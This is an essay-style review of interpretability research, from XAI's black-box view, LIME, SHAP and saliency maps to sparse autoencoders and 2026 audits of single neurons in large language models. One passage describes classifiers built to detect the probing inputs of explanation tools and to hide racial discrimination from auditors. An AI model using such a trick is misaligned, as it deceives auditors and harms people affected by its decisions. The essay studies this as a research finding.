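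Other researchers chose the black-box view as a method. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) recommended treating every model as a function that a researcher can query but not open. They favored this approach for its flexibility, since one tool can then explain any model and people can compare the explanations. Their argument holds even if a model's inner parts are readable.

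Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, disputed the usual contrast between readable linear models and unreadable deep ones. The essay separates three things that people mean by a transparent model:

- Simulatability: a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: every input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning.
- Algorithmic transparency: the training method comes with guarantees, such as always reaching the same solution.

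Linear models clearly do better on the last of these. But a linear model with thousands of inputs is not simulatable, and a compact neural network may be easier to work through than a very deep decision tree. Even a weight that looks readable can mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on the model's other inputs.

Suppose a vaccine halves the risk of flu, from 20% to 10% for old people and from 4% to 2% for young people. If 900 of 1,000 vaccinated people are old, but only 100 of 1,000 unvaccinated people are, then 92 of the vaccinated catch flu (90 old and 2 young), compared with 56 of the unvaccinated (20 old and 36 young). A model without age as an input will give vaccination a weight that raises the predicted risk of flu. A doctor who reads that weight will understand the model correctly but wrongly conclude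 that the vaccine is harmful.

Researchers therefore generally agreed that deep networks were opaque in practice and that users needed explanations, but there was no consensus that the networks' parts were impossible to read. Of the four premises in the first section, XAI researchers relied mainly on the one that explanations must come from outside the network. They also widely accepted a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Little evidence supported DARPA's chart of this trade-off, which Gunning and Aha described in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) as a notional graph, not a plot of measurements.

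Official wording changed slowly. A page on the website of the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E's *XAI* (2022), said the programme was needed because autonomous systems could not currently explain their decisions. It nearly repeats Gunning's text from 2017, so it is better evidence of how agencies reuse descriptions than of what anyone believed in 2022.

### How the surveys classified unit-level findings

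| Survey or essay | Unit-level work it covers | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Images altered to excite chosen units | Post-hoc explanation, by visualisation |
| Guidotti and colleagues | The sentiment neuron; a tool for viewing activations | Black-box inspection, by "other approaches" |
| Gilpin and colleagues | Network Dissection; preferred images | Representation, role of individual units |
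| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Network Dissection; preferred images | Post-hoc explanation of image networks |

Guidotti and colleagues gave this work the least space. In their summary, they sort 55 works by the problem each addresses, and only three of them explain a network through the activity of its neurons. One of those three is about how a network compresses information during training, not what any unit means. They call the discovery of the sentiment neuron "worth mentioning" and cover it in one sentence.

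In *Explaining Explanations* (2018), Gilpin, Bau and colleagues separated explanations of processing (why this input led to that output) from explanations of representation (what information the network contains), and divided the latter into the roles of layers, units and directions. They also answered the argument that a network performs too many operations for anyone to follow. A ResNet carries out about 10 billion operations to classify one image, but it organises them into about 100 layers of 64 to 2,048 channels each. That makes at most about 200,000 channels, or one for every 50,000 operations. This is still far too many to study by hand, but it is much less work than tracing every operation.

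Barredo Arrieta and colleagues covered image units fairly but were less reliable on text. They wrote that researchers had made few contributions to explaining recurrent networks, and that one study's visualization technique used "finite horizon n-grams" to find interpretable cells. This appears to be the study in which Karpathy and colleagues found cells that track quotations and line length. If so, the survey misdescribes it, because Karpathy and colleagues used the n-gram model only to compare prediction accuracy, not to find the cells. The survey also does not mention that a network had developed a cell for quotations.

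The classification also made the black-box label hard to remove. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues called a technique "post-hoc" if it explains a model that is not transparent by design, even if the technique examines the model's units. They treated interpretability as a property of a model's design and explainability as something researchers can add later. A deep network therefore stays in the opaque category whatever researchers discover inside it, and even a complete account of every weight would count as a post-hoc explanation.

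Lipton's scheme accommodated interpretable units more easily. It defines transparency in terms of how a model works, and a unit with a known meaning is at least a step towards decomposability. Yet Lipton classed preferred images as post-hoc explanation, along with the lists of neighbouring words that people use to inspect word2vec. Lipton did acknowledge that the division between transparency and post-hoc explanation is not absolute.

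### DARPA's teams and labelled neurons

Clancey writes in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* that DARPA's programme ran from 2017 to 2021. It paid 11 teams to build explainable systems and another to study the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha describe three strategies: changing deep networks so that they learn more explainable features, using models with a readable structure, and treating a model as a black box while fitting a simpler one to its behaviour. When planning the first strategy, DARPA already counted methods for attaching concepts to network nodes among the promising research.

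A team led by Raytheon BBN, which included researchers from MIT, used such labels to answer questions about pictures. The team built on the 2015 study by Zhou and others, matching individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. When those neurons were active, the system could produce a sentence such as "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars". A team led by Charles River Analytics searched networks for concepts that users had defined, then included or removed each concept in experiments to measure its effect on the output. Researchers at Oregon State University trained a second network to reduce a decision network's logic to a small set of features, which experts could describe in words.

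Ignorance therefore cannot explain why the black-box view survived, but the programme's standard of success helps to explain it. Gunning and Aha wrote that researchers must judge an explanation by how much it helps people, and listed measures such as users' satisfaction, their ability to predict the system, their performance on a task and whether they trust the system when they should. A neuron label could pass such a test only as part of something shown to users.

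They also drew a lesson from older AI systems, which worked by explicit logical steps and could print each one. Those systems still did not give users what they needed, because a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation. On this view, even a fully readable neural network would leave most of XAI's problem unsolved.

### One decision, explained to one person

XAI researchers mostly wanted to explain decisions to the people who used them or were affected by them. Gunning's list of users' questions begins with "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?". Guidotti and colleagues pointed to the European Union's data protection law, which was about to give people some right to meaningful explanations of automated decisions, although lawyers disagreed about the extent of that right. Lipton added that people should be able to contest a decision, so an explanation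 must make claims that they can check and, if the claims are false, use to change the outcome. Knowing that a unit in a network detects lamps would not give someone who was refused a loan an explanation they could use in this way.

The work on units also came largely from tasks where nobody needed such an explanation. The evidence for readable units was strongest for photographs of cats, lamps and bedrooms. Guidotti and colleagues wrote that people can accept any black box if it only reports whether a picture contains a cat and nothing important depends on the answer.

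Still, units can help explain single decisions. Zhou and colleagues used labelled units for this purpose, and the method is simple when a class score is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ.

Each product is exactly what one unit contributes. Take an invented network that scores a photograph for "bedroom":

| Unit | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
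| Bed | 6 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Lamp | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Washbasin | 2 | −0.5 | −1 |
| All units without a label | | | 2 |
| Total | | | 5 |

The network labeled the image "bedroom" mainly because of the bed, while the washbasin counted against that label. This explanation came from inside the network and answers "Why did you do that?" Other questions on Gunning's list, such as "When do you fail?", concern the model in general. Knowledge of units is more useful for answering those questions than an explanation of one decision. Researchers showed this when they used an activation atlas to predict that adding a baseball to a picture of a whale would make the network label it a shark.

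The difference in questions explains why XAI researchers preferred other tools, but it does not justify the claim that the inside of a network has nothing to offer them. Another obstacle was practical, because most unit-level studies only labeled units and left users to work out the explanation themselves. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues endorsed the view that a truly explainable model should not leave this to users, since people with different backgrounds may reach different conclusions.

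### Partial coverage and few practical results

In the bedroom example, unlabelled units contribute 2 of the 5 points. The explanation is only slightly incomplete if these units respond to pillows, but it leaves out what an engineer most needs to know if they respond to a property website's watermark on its bedroom photographs.

Network Dissection gave an acceptable label to roughly half the units in AlexNet's fifth layer, and Karpathy guessed that about 5% of recurrent cells were interpretable. These results were a good reason to accept the milder form of the black-box claim, that most of any network remained uninterpreted.

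Limited coverage is less convincing as the reason XAI looked elsewhere, since saliency maps also highlight only a small part of the computation. Gilpin and colleagues noticed that research on representations was scarce compared with research on processing, and they attributed this to the difficulty of evaluating it, not its coverage. Researchers can score a simpler model that imitates a network by counting how often the two agree and how many terms the simpler model has, then compare methods on both measures. There was no equally obvious way to score how well a label explains a unit.

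The shortage of practical results is a stronger explanation. Before 2020, people had used knowledge of units to remove visible flaws from generated pictures and to find some odd mistakes, but not to make a medical or financial system safer. DARPA wanted explanations that improved users' performance, and no one had shown that a list of lamp and snow detectors did that.

One experiment that Gilpin and colleagues describe came closer to what an auditor would want, because it tested an internal explanation against a known fault. It used concept activation vectors, which are directions in a layer that line up with a concept. Researchers printed the name of the class on training images and varied how often the name was correct. They could then determine which networks relied on the printed words and check whether the direction for "printed words" identified the same networks. But the experiment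 used directions rather than single units, and the researchers had planted the faults themselves.

The evidence that outside explanations were useful was also modest. Guidotti and colleagues cite a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The explanation tool LIME exposed this fault, and the example became a favourite argument for using it. LIME's inventors had deliberately trained the classifier badly. They showed its answers to 27 graduate students, 10 of whom trusted it at first. After seeing LIME's explanations, only 3 did. The explanations helped, but the test was small and covered only one planted fault.

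### Rudin's case for doing without deep networks

In 2019 Cynthia Rudin, who builds interpretable models, argued that people should use them for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. She reasoned that an explanation that always agreed with the network would make the network unnecessary, while if it disagreed in 10% of cases, nobody could be sure it was right about a particular case. She also denied that interpretable models are much less accurate when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised facts. For example, a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS.

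On such data, reading a network's units is unnecessary if a rule list predicts just as well. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues accepted a version of this point, writing that more complex models need not be more accurate when the data are well structured and the features are good. They expected a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability only when the target is itself complex and there is enough varied data to train a complex model.

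Photographs and text usually meet those conditions. Nobody can write a useful rule about the brightness of pixel 4,017, because the pixel has no meaning by itself. Someone has to turn pixels into facts such as "contains a bed" before a readable model can use them, and a deep network learns to do that during training. Lipton pointed out that linear models often need heavily processed inputs to match deep networks, and that their weights may then no longer be easy to interpret.

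Rudin's argument therefore gives people who work on parole or credit a good reason to ignore the research on units, but it isn't evidence that an image network's units are unreadable. It counts at least as strongly against the outside explanations that XAI researchers preferred, which were Rudin's main target.

### How well the preferred tools worked

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues reported that explaining single decisions and scoring the importance of inputs were increasingly the most common ways to explain deep networks. LIME, SHAP and saliency maps are the best-known examples.

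To explain one classification of a photograph, LIME divides the photograph into patches, hides random sets of them and records how the network's answer changes. It then fits a simple linear model g to the network f by making

Σ π(z)[f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

as small as possible. Here z is an altered photograph, π(z) gives more weight to those close to the original, and Ω(g) penalises a complicated g. The patches with the largest positive weights in g are the explanation.

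SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among team members. It adds the inputs in every possible order, measures how much each one changes the output when added, and averages each input's changes. With many inputs there are too many orders to try, so the program has to approximate these averages.

Two invented networks show what such scores can miss. One answers "bedroom" if it sees a bed or a pillow, the other only if it sees both:

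| Visible in the photograph | "Either" network | "Both" network |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Bed only | 1 | 0 |
| Pillow only | 1 | 0 |
| Bed and pillow | 1 | 1 |

For a photograph with a bed and a pillow, SHAP gives each object 0.5 in both networks. In the "either" network, whichever object comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing. In the "both" network, the first adds nothing and the second adds 1. SHAP averages over the two orders, so the scores are the same. A linear model fitted to the four rows, weighted equally, also gives each object 0.5 in both networks. These scores don't show that if someone covers the pillow, the "either" network still outputs "bedroom" and the "both" network does not. A researcher could find this difference by reading the weights, or without looking inside the network, by covering the pillow and checking the output.

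Saliency maps have a different weakness. They use the slope of the output, which can be zero at an input that matters. Take

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

Raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the output is flat between x = 1 and x = 2, so at x = 2 the slope is zero and the map is blank. An input that changes the output should get some credit, and two networks that compute the same function should get the same explanation. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues cite a study showing that most methods of scoring inputs break at least one of these basic requirements. They cite another in which three popular methods gave wrong explanations even for simple linear networks, where the right answer is known. Lipton warned that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

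In 2018 Julius Adebayo and others at Google ran a more basic check by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and seeing whether the saliency maps changed. Some did, including those made from the plain gradient. But maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, stayed much the same even when the upper layers had random weights. These maps outline the object in a photograph by picking out edges, so they would look convincing even for a network that could not recognise the object. Zhou and colleagues had included an untrained AlexNet when they compared networks, so the research on units had better controls on this point.

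LIME and SHAP can also be fooled. In 2020 Dylan Slack and others, including LIME's co-inventor Sameer Singh, built classifiers that discriminated by race on real records. Both tools work by altering inputs, and the altered records often look unlike real ones. The classifiers detected such records and did not discriminate on them, so the explanations often failed to show that race was the deciding factor. Geirhos and colleagues later used a similar trick on preferred images. Someone who controls a model can therefore manipulate both outside explanations and preferred images to mislead an auditor.

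### Tests that could fail, and communities that seldom met

Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos, who had found that networks can classify well with little class selectivity, published a broader criticism in 2020. They argued that interpretability researchers relied too much on intuition and too rarely made falsifiable claims. For example, a researcher might call a unit a dog detector because the images that activate it most show dogs, without saying what result would disprove this.

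The complaint was fair for much of the early work, especially rows of top-activating images and coloured passages of text, but less fair for the best of it. Bau and colleagues tested whether a rotated layer had as many concept detectors as the original, and could have found that it did. Lakretz and colleagues predicted which sentences a network would get wrong before testing it on them.

Leavitt and Morcos used saliency maps and single neurons as case studies and found that the evidence was poor in both. Poor evidence therefore cannot explain why XAI researchers chose saliency maps over single neurons. They may have found the maps easier to accept because, unlike neuron labels, the maps answered their question.

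Another possible cause is that researchers worked in separate communities. Guidotti and colleagues observed that machine learning researchers mostly tried to describe how black boxes work, while data mining researchers were more interested in explaining decisions, even without understanding the system behind them. This fits their survey, which covers rules and decision trees far more than neurons. But the communities overlapped. David Bau co-wrote both *Network Dissection* and one of the main surveys of explanation methods, and DARPA's teams brought the two kinds of work together.

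In 2024 Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe described a later divide between researchers who had long studied language models within natural language processing and a newer group, connected with AI safety, that called its work "mechanistic interpretability". Sharkey and colleagues accept that the name is partly cultural in origin. The divide cannot have shaped the surveys of 2018 and 2019, because they came before most of the newer group's work, but it may explain why some researchers later ignored each other's results.

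The record best supports three explanations. XAI researchers wanted to justify individual decisions to users, they classified models as transparent only if they were designed to be, and knowing what individual units did had produced few practical benefits. Researchers had interpreted only part of each network, which was a good reason for caution but does not explain the preference for saliency maps. Rudin's argument applies to tabular data with meaningful features, not to images or text. None of these reasons is evidence that a network's parts cannot be interpreted, and the surveys offered little other evidence for that claim.

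### Inner mechanisms in recent work

In 2019, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues grouped Network Dissection and feature visualization with saliency maps. By 2025, researchers were classifying these early studies differently. Sharkey and colleagues divide interpretability into three lines of work: building models that are readable by design, explaining why a model made a particular decision (which includes LIME and SHAP), and explaining how a model solves a whole class of problems. They place Network Dissection and feature visualization at the start of the third line, as early attempts to find out what a model's components do across many decisions.

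The new category gives the study of inner mechanisms its own purpose, so a unit label can be useful without satisfying a loan applicant. But Sharkey and colleagues also wrote that developers almost never understand the mechanisms behind a system's abilities, and the field was still far from most of its practical goals. They rejected single neurons as the natural parts of a network because many are polysemantic. Their black-box claim concerns how little people have understood so far, and they treat it as a reason to study the inside of networks.

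Researchers in this line of work also face the problem that Adebayo's group exposed, since the "dead salmon" cases collected by Méloux and colleagues include methods that examine a network's internal parts.

There is also a philosophical dispute about what a label on a unit describes. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) sorts papers by what they assume about a network's representations. It classifies Lipton's essay as treating representations as meaningful, but with a structure that people impose for their own purposes. Its evidence that Lipton sees the structure as imposed is weak, since the passage it cites is about why people want interpretations, not what networks contain. Network Dissection shows how structure can be partly imposed and partly discovered. People choose the list of concepts, but the rotation test showed that the matches also depend on something the network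 learned in training.

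## Can single neurons in large language models be read?

The networks in which researchers found lamp units, quotation cells and the sentiment neuron are tiny by current standards, and none of them is a transformer. Researchers have given opposite answers for large language models. In 2023, teams at OpenAI and Anthropic could make sense of very few neurons. In late 2026, researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic reported that neurons are far easier to read than the 2023 results suggested, but they used different models and different tests.

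### What a neuron reads and what it adds

In a large model, the running total that a transformer keeps at each position, also called the residual stream, is a list of several thousand numbers. An MLP neuron uses this list to compute its activation, which sets how much of its fixed vector it adds. In many recent models, including the one that Tigges and colleagues studied, a neuron has two sets of input weights, g and u. If x is the running total, rescaled to a standard size, the activation is

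a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ),

and the neuron adds a × w to the total. Training fixes g, u and w, so only a changes with the text.

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero, so g · x works as a gate. Some invented values show the effect:

| Gate, g · x | u · x | Activation | What the neuron adds |
|---|---|---|---|
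| 3 (open) | 2 | 5.72 | 5.72w |
| 3 (open) | −2 | −5.72 | −5.72w |
| −3 (shut) | 2 | −0.28 | −0.28w |
| −3 (shut) | −2 | 0.28 | 0.28w |

When the gate is open, the neuron can add a large positive or negative multiple of w to the total. The two directions may mean different things, so Cammarata counts each neuron as two "poles".

A researcher can interpret a neuron from the texts that activate it or from how its output vector, w, affects the model's output. The model finally scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the running total with that token's vector, t. Ignoring later layers and rescaling, a neuron with activation a changes the score by a(w · t). If w · t is 0.5 for "John" and 0 for "Mary", an activation of 4 adds 2 to the score for "John" and doesn't change the score for "Mary".

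The two approaches can give very different impressions of the same neuron. Shone and Dunlap describe one in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active when the text concerns the author of the fourth Gospel and also when it concerns a password-cracking program. Judged by its inputs, the neuron mixes religion with computer security. But the program is John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely. (It does so with a negative activation, so the vector it adds points along −w.)

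*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provides a database of automated descriptions of when each neuron in the model activates. By automated measures, the descriptions are about as good as a human expert's. The description of this neuron does not mention John, so a good description of a neuron's inputs can still leave out what the neuron contributes.

### Why researchers turned away from neurons

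Most early work on language models looked only at inputs. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and others reported a problem with this in BERT, an early transformer. What a neuron seemed to mean depended on which collection of text they searched. Suppose a neuron responds to lists of people's names. Its top passages would be team line-ups in sports reports and casts in film reviews, so one researcher might label it "football" and another "actors".

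In 2023 Wes Gurnee and others added to the evidence that single neurons respond to many unrelated inputs. The same year Steven Bills, Cammarata and others at OpenAI automated the search for what neurons mean. They gave GPT-4 passages marked with a neuron's activations and had it write a short description. GPT-4 then used only the description to guess the activations, and the researchers scored the guesses against the real values. The neurons came from GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. Cammarata recalls that about 1.7% of them were interpretable by the team's most generous measure.

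Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic had a person rate how interpretable neurons from a one-layer transformer were, on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

These scores were discouraging, but a low score could mean that GPT-4 wrote a poor description or guessed badly from a good one, as well as that the neuron was messy. The John neuron would probably have scored poorly, since a description would have had to cover both Gospels and password crackers. Anthropic's small model was also an extreme case, with only 512 MLP neurons for everything it had learned about language, so even sensible groupings would have had to be very broad.

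### Sparse autoencoders

The leading explanation for these results was superposition, which Anthropic had already produced in a toy network. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, the network had to represent 400 features with only 30 neurons.

If large models do the same, a sparse autoencoder may be able to recover the hidden directions. It takes a list of activations, x, and computes a strength for every item in a dictionary,

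fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ),

then tries to rebuild the list as x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each dᵢ is a direction of length 1. Training adjusts all the e, b and d values to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term rewards an accurate copy. The second, an L1 penalty like the one used to find the sentiment neuron, pushes the autoencoder to use only a few items at a time.

The earlier example with two units and three concepts shows how the penalty works. A poodle produced the activations (1, 0), a beagle (0, 1) and a car (1, 1). Suppose the dictionary has a direction for each, with (0.71, 0.71) for the car. The autoencoder could rebuild (1, 1) from the two dog directions, with strengths of 1 and 1, or from the car direction alone, with a strength of 1.41. The penalty is lower for the car direction because the dog directions' strengths add up to 2.

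Bricken and others trained such dictionaries, with between 512 and 131,072 items, on their model's 512 neurons, and studied one with 4,096 items in detail. The items were easier to interpret than the neurons, and unlike Network Dissection, the method doesn't require a list of concepts beforehand. Many researchers adopted it. In August 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson) still described neurons as polysemantic and dictionaries as a way to deal with that.

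The disadvantage is that a researcher then studies an approximation of the model. Even with a perfect dictionary, the penalty makes the copy inexact. If λ is 0.2, the car's best strength is 1.31 instead of 1.41, because the lower strength reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. These errors add up, and Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the running total at one layer with an autoencoder's copy made a model predict text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This estimate was an extrapolation, and Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that it is hard to find the right curve to extrapolate from. Still, if the model performs much worse with the copy, the dictionary must be missing some of what the original learned.

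### Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B

Researchers had begun to return to neurons before Cammarata's essay appeared in October 2026. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. Cammarata added an estimate of how many neurons a person can understand. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and researchers did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

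The figure depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An automated tool listed several unrelated jobs for this neuron. Inspection showed that it was often predicting "boat" as the next word, which the tool missed because it used only earlier text. As with the John neuron, the output connected inputs that seemed unrelated.

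Recursive generalization can also hide connections between the things a neuron detects. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could reasonably call it polysemantic. An auditor who knows about such chains will find more of these connections, but may also find some that aren't real, because most pairs of ideas are related in some way.

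Cammarata acknowledges much of this. He warns that the share depends on how many weak activations the auditor includes and what the auditor counts as one thing, and he advises against treating the number as precise. In smaller samples that included only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. This is a weaker standard than having a single function, and it is closer to the question that superposition raises.

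### Goodfire's tests of written descriptions

In November, Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues published tests that rely less on an auditor's judgement. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, whose MLP layers contain many separate groups of neurons, called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token.

They first tested how many activations the model needs. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero for each token, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If weak activations hardly matter, a label that fits only a neuron's strongest activations leaves out much less, which would answer the objection based on Zhou and colleagues' horse detector.

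The activity is sparse, but less so than the 92.2% figure suggests. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but inneratom-ai points out that the model also has an expert that is always on, which they left untouched. Including that expert, they kept about 18% of the active neurons, which implies that it has roughly 500 neurons in each layer. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12% had to be kept to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

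The 2.9% rise in loss also needs correcting, because the scale hides how much harder each further improvement is. Bushnaq had made the same complaint about papers on autoencoders. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, of which 1.7 comes from randomness in text that no model could predict. A 2.9% rise is 0.058, which is 19% of the 0.3 that a better model could still remove. Whether that rise is modest depends on which abilities it affects.

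Tigges and colleagues then traced the circuit around each neuron, meaning the earlier neurons that drive it and the later ones that use its output, and grouped cases with similar circuits into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare mode for tornadoes. Grouping by circuit rather than by topic lets researchers test whether two uses of a neuron are the same, although they still have to decide how similar two circuits must be to count as one mode.

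Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways:

- Prediction: given the description, a second model told passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Simulation: a model used the description to guess the neuron's activation at each token where it fires strongly. Putting the guesses in place of the real values repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
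- Excitation: from the descriptions, agents wrote text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The prediction test is easier than it sounds because random text is usually about something else. A description as vague as "American places" would separate passages about Colorado from most random passages. Even 95% accuracy would also not be enough to find a rarely active neuron's activations in ordinary text. If a neuron fires strongly in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge is right about 95% of those passages and 95% of the rest, it would correctly pick out 95 passages and wrongly pick out 4,995 others.

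Simulation is a much harder test because a description has to be precise enough to stand in for the neuron. If removing the neuron raises the loss from L to L₀, and the best possible substitute would bring it back down to L₁, then the score for a substitute that reaches L₂ is

(L₀ − L₂) / (L₀ − L₁).

A vague description would produce activations in the wrong places and repair little, so 73% is strong evidence that the descriptions capture most of what these neurons do when they fire strongly. But 73% is an average, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

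The excitation test is the text equivalent of feature visualization for images, except that the agents worked from a description instead of a gradient. Their success is therefore evidence that the description is right about the neuron's strongest responses, but the test does not cover weaker ones.

### Two unrelated concepts at once

In work published later in November, Shone and Dunlap judged neurons mainly by their outputs. They used a tool called the J-lens to read which concepts a neuron's vector adds to the running total, and checked their interpretations by switching neurons off. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

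This standard is more lenient than the old one. The John neuron meets it, although its inputs have little in common. A hypothetical neuron that adds "John" when its activation is negative and "Tuesday" when it is positive would also meet it, because it never adds both at once. This leniency seems right if the aim is to know what a neuron is doing at a given moment, but predicting when the neuron will fire still requires explaining its inputs.

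Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Earlier researchers had thought each layer might use its own code, so a vector that means "John" in layer 28 could mean something else in layer 10. If the code stays roughly the same, a researcher can compare neurons across layers without first translating between them.

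### Which percentages can be compared

| Source | Model | What the figure counts | Judge | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and others, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons | GPT-4 | A description predicts activations well enough (most generous measure) | about 1.7% |
| Bricken and others, 2023 | One-layer transformer | Neurons | A person | Rating from 0 to 14 | median 0 |
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | Researchers' preliminary audits | One main job, with related offshoots allowed | about 90% |
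| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Expert-neuron activations | Rise in loss | Removing them raises loss by 2.9% | 92.2% |
| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Passages of text | A language model | A description separates activating passages from random ones | 95% |
| Shone and Dunlap | Includes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Sampled cases | J-lens readings and ablation | A neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once | about 1% or less |
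| inneratom-ai | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | All active neurons | Rise in loss | Share needed to keep the rise to 2.9% | 12% |

Only the two figures based on loss, 7.8% and 12%, are directly comparable, because they measure nearly the same thing in the same model. Both measure how many neurons a model needs at once, not how many a person can understand. A model could use very few neurons per token even if a person could not understand any of them.

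At least three things changed between the 1.7% figure in 2023 and the 90% figure in 2026: the models were newer, the tools were better and the standard was different. Cammarata credits both the models and the tools. Applying the 2026 methods to GPT-2 XL would help separate these causes, as would scoring Qwen3-32B the way Bills and others scored GPT-2 XL.

Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the score. A neuron that responds to Colorado on its positive side and to cooking on its negative side has two jobs, but each of its poles has only one. The 90% figure is therefore a share of poles, not neurons. If 90% of poles have one main job, and the two poles of a neuron are independent, then both poles have one main job in only 81% of neurons. This difference is too small to explain away the result, and treating the poles separately is sensible when they add opposite vectors.

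Both figures come from testing written descriptions, but the 95% is the share of passages that a judge classified correctly, while the 1.7% is the share of neurons whose descriptions passed a cut-off. A description could separate activating passages from random text very well and still fail to predict how strongly the neuron responds to each word.

### More neurons in larger models

All the results on sparsity in Goodfire's paper came from one model. inneratom-ai applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights, 17 of them dense (without experts) and six with experts. Gemma 3's pattern, in which larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, held in all four dense families:

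| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

This supports part of the premise that size makes networks harder to understand. Someone who spent one minute on each neuron that the largest Gemma 3 model uses for a single token would need more than two years of full-time work. But the smallest model would take nearly six weeks, so reading by hand was never practical for either. From the smallest Gemma 3 to the largest, the number of weights rises 100-fold, but the number of neurons, and therefore the workload, rises only 36-fold. A neuron's description can also be reused for every token on which the neuron fires.

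The number of neurons is therefore mainly a reason to automate the reading, as Goodfire did with its agents. It also makes errors in the descriptions matter more. If 286,000 neurons are active on a token and 2% of their descriptions are wrong, more than 5,000 neurons would be misdescribed.

inneratom-ai raised a separate doubt about models with experts. Expert neurons look unusually selective, in that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. But the router has already sorted the tokens, so an expert that receives mostly numbers will contain neurons that respond mostly to numbers. In two models, the neurons looked almost as selective when an ordinary clustering program sorted the tokens instead. Much of the apparent selectivity there came from the sorting. inneratom-ai had not checked this in the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the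 token, so the same explanation may not apply.

### Unfamiliar text

The problem that Bolukbasi and others found in BERT has reappeared in a new form. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's work but asked what text it was based on. People want to understand models partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in untested situations, but a description that works on ordinary documents may fail on the text that matters most for this purpose.

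The post lists kinds of text to try, including random words, attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, and tokens that make models behave oddly. In one especially useful suggestion, a researcher could invent a random set of rules for how a small system changes, show the model some observations of it and ask for the next one. The model would have to learn the pattern from the prompt, so memorised associations such as "Titanic" and "boat" would help little. If the descriptions still predicted which neurons fire and what they contribute, they would describe general functions rather than familiar topics.

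testingthewaters also proposes a simple baseline: an explanation should tell a person more about what the model will do than reading the prompt does. Many neuron labels might fail this test. Knowing that a neuron for Colorado is active adds little when the prompt is about Denver. It would be more informative if the neuron were active when the prompt did not mention the state at all.

### From readable neurons to a readable model

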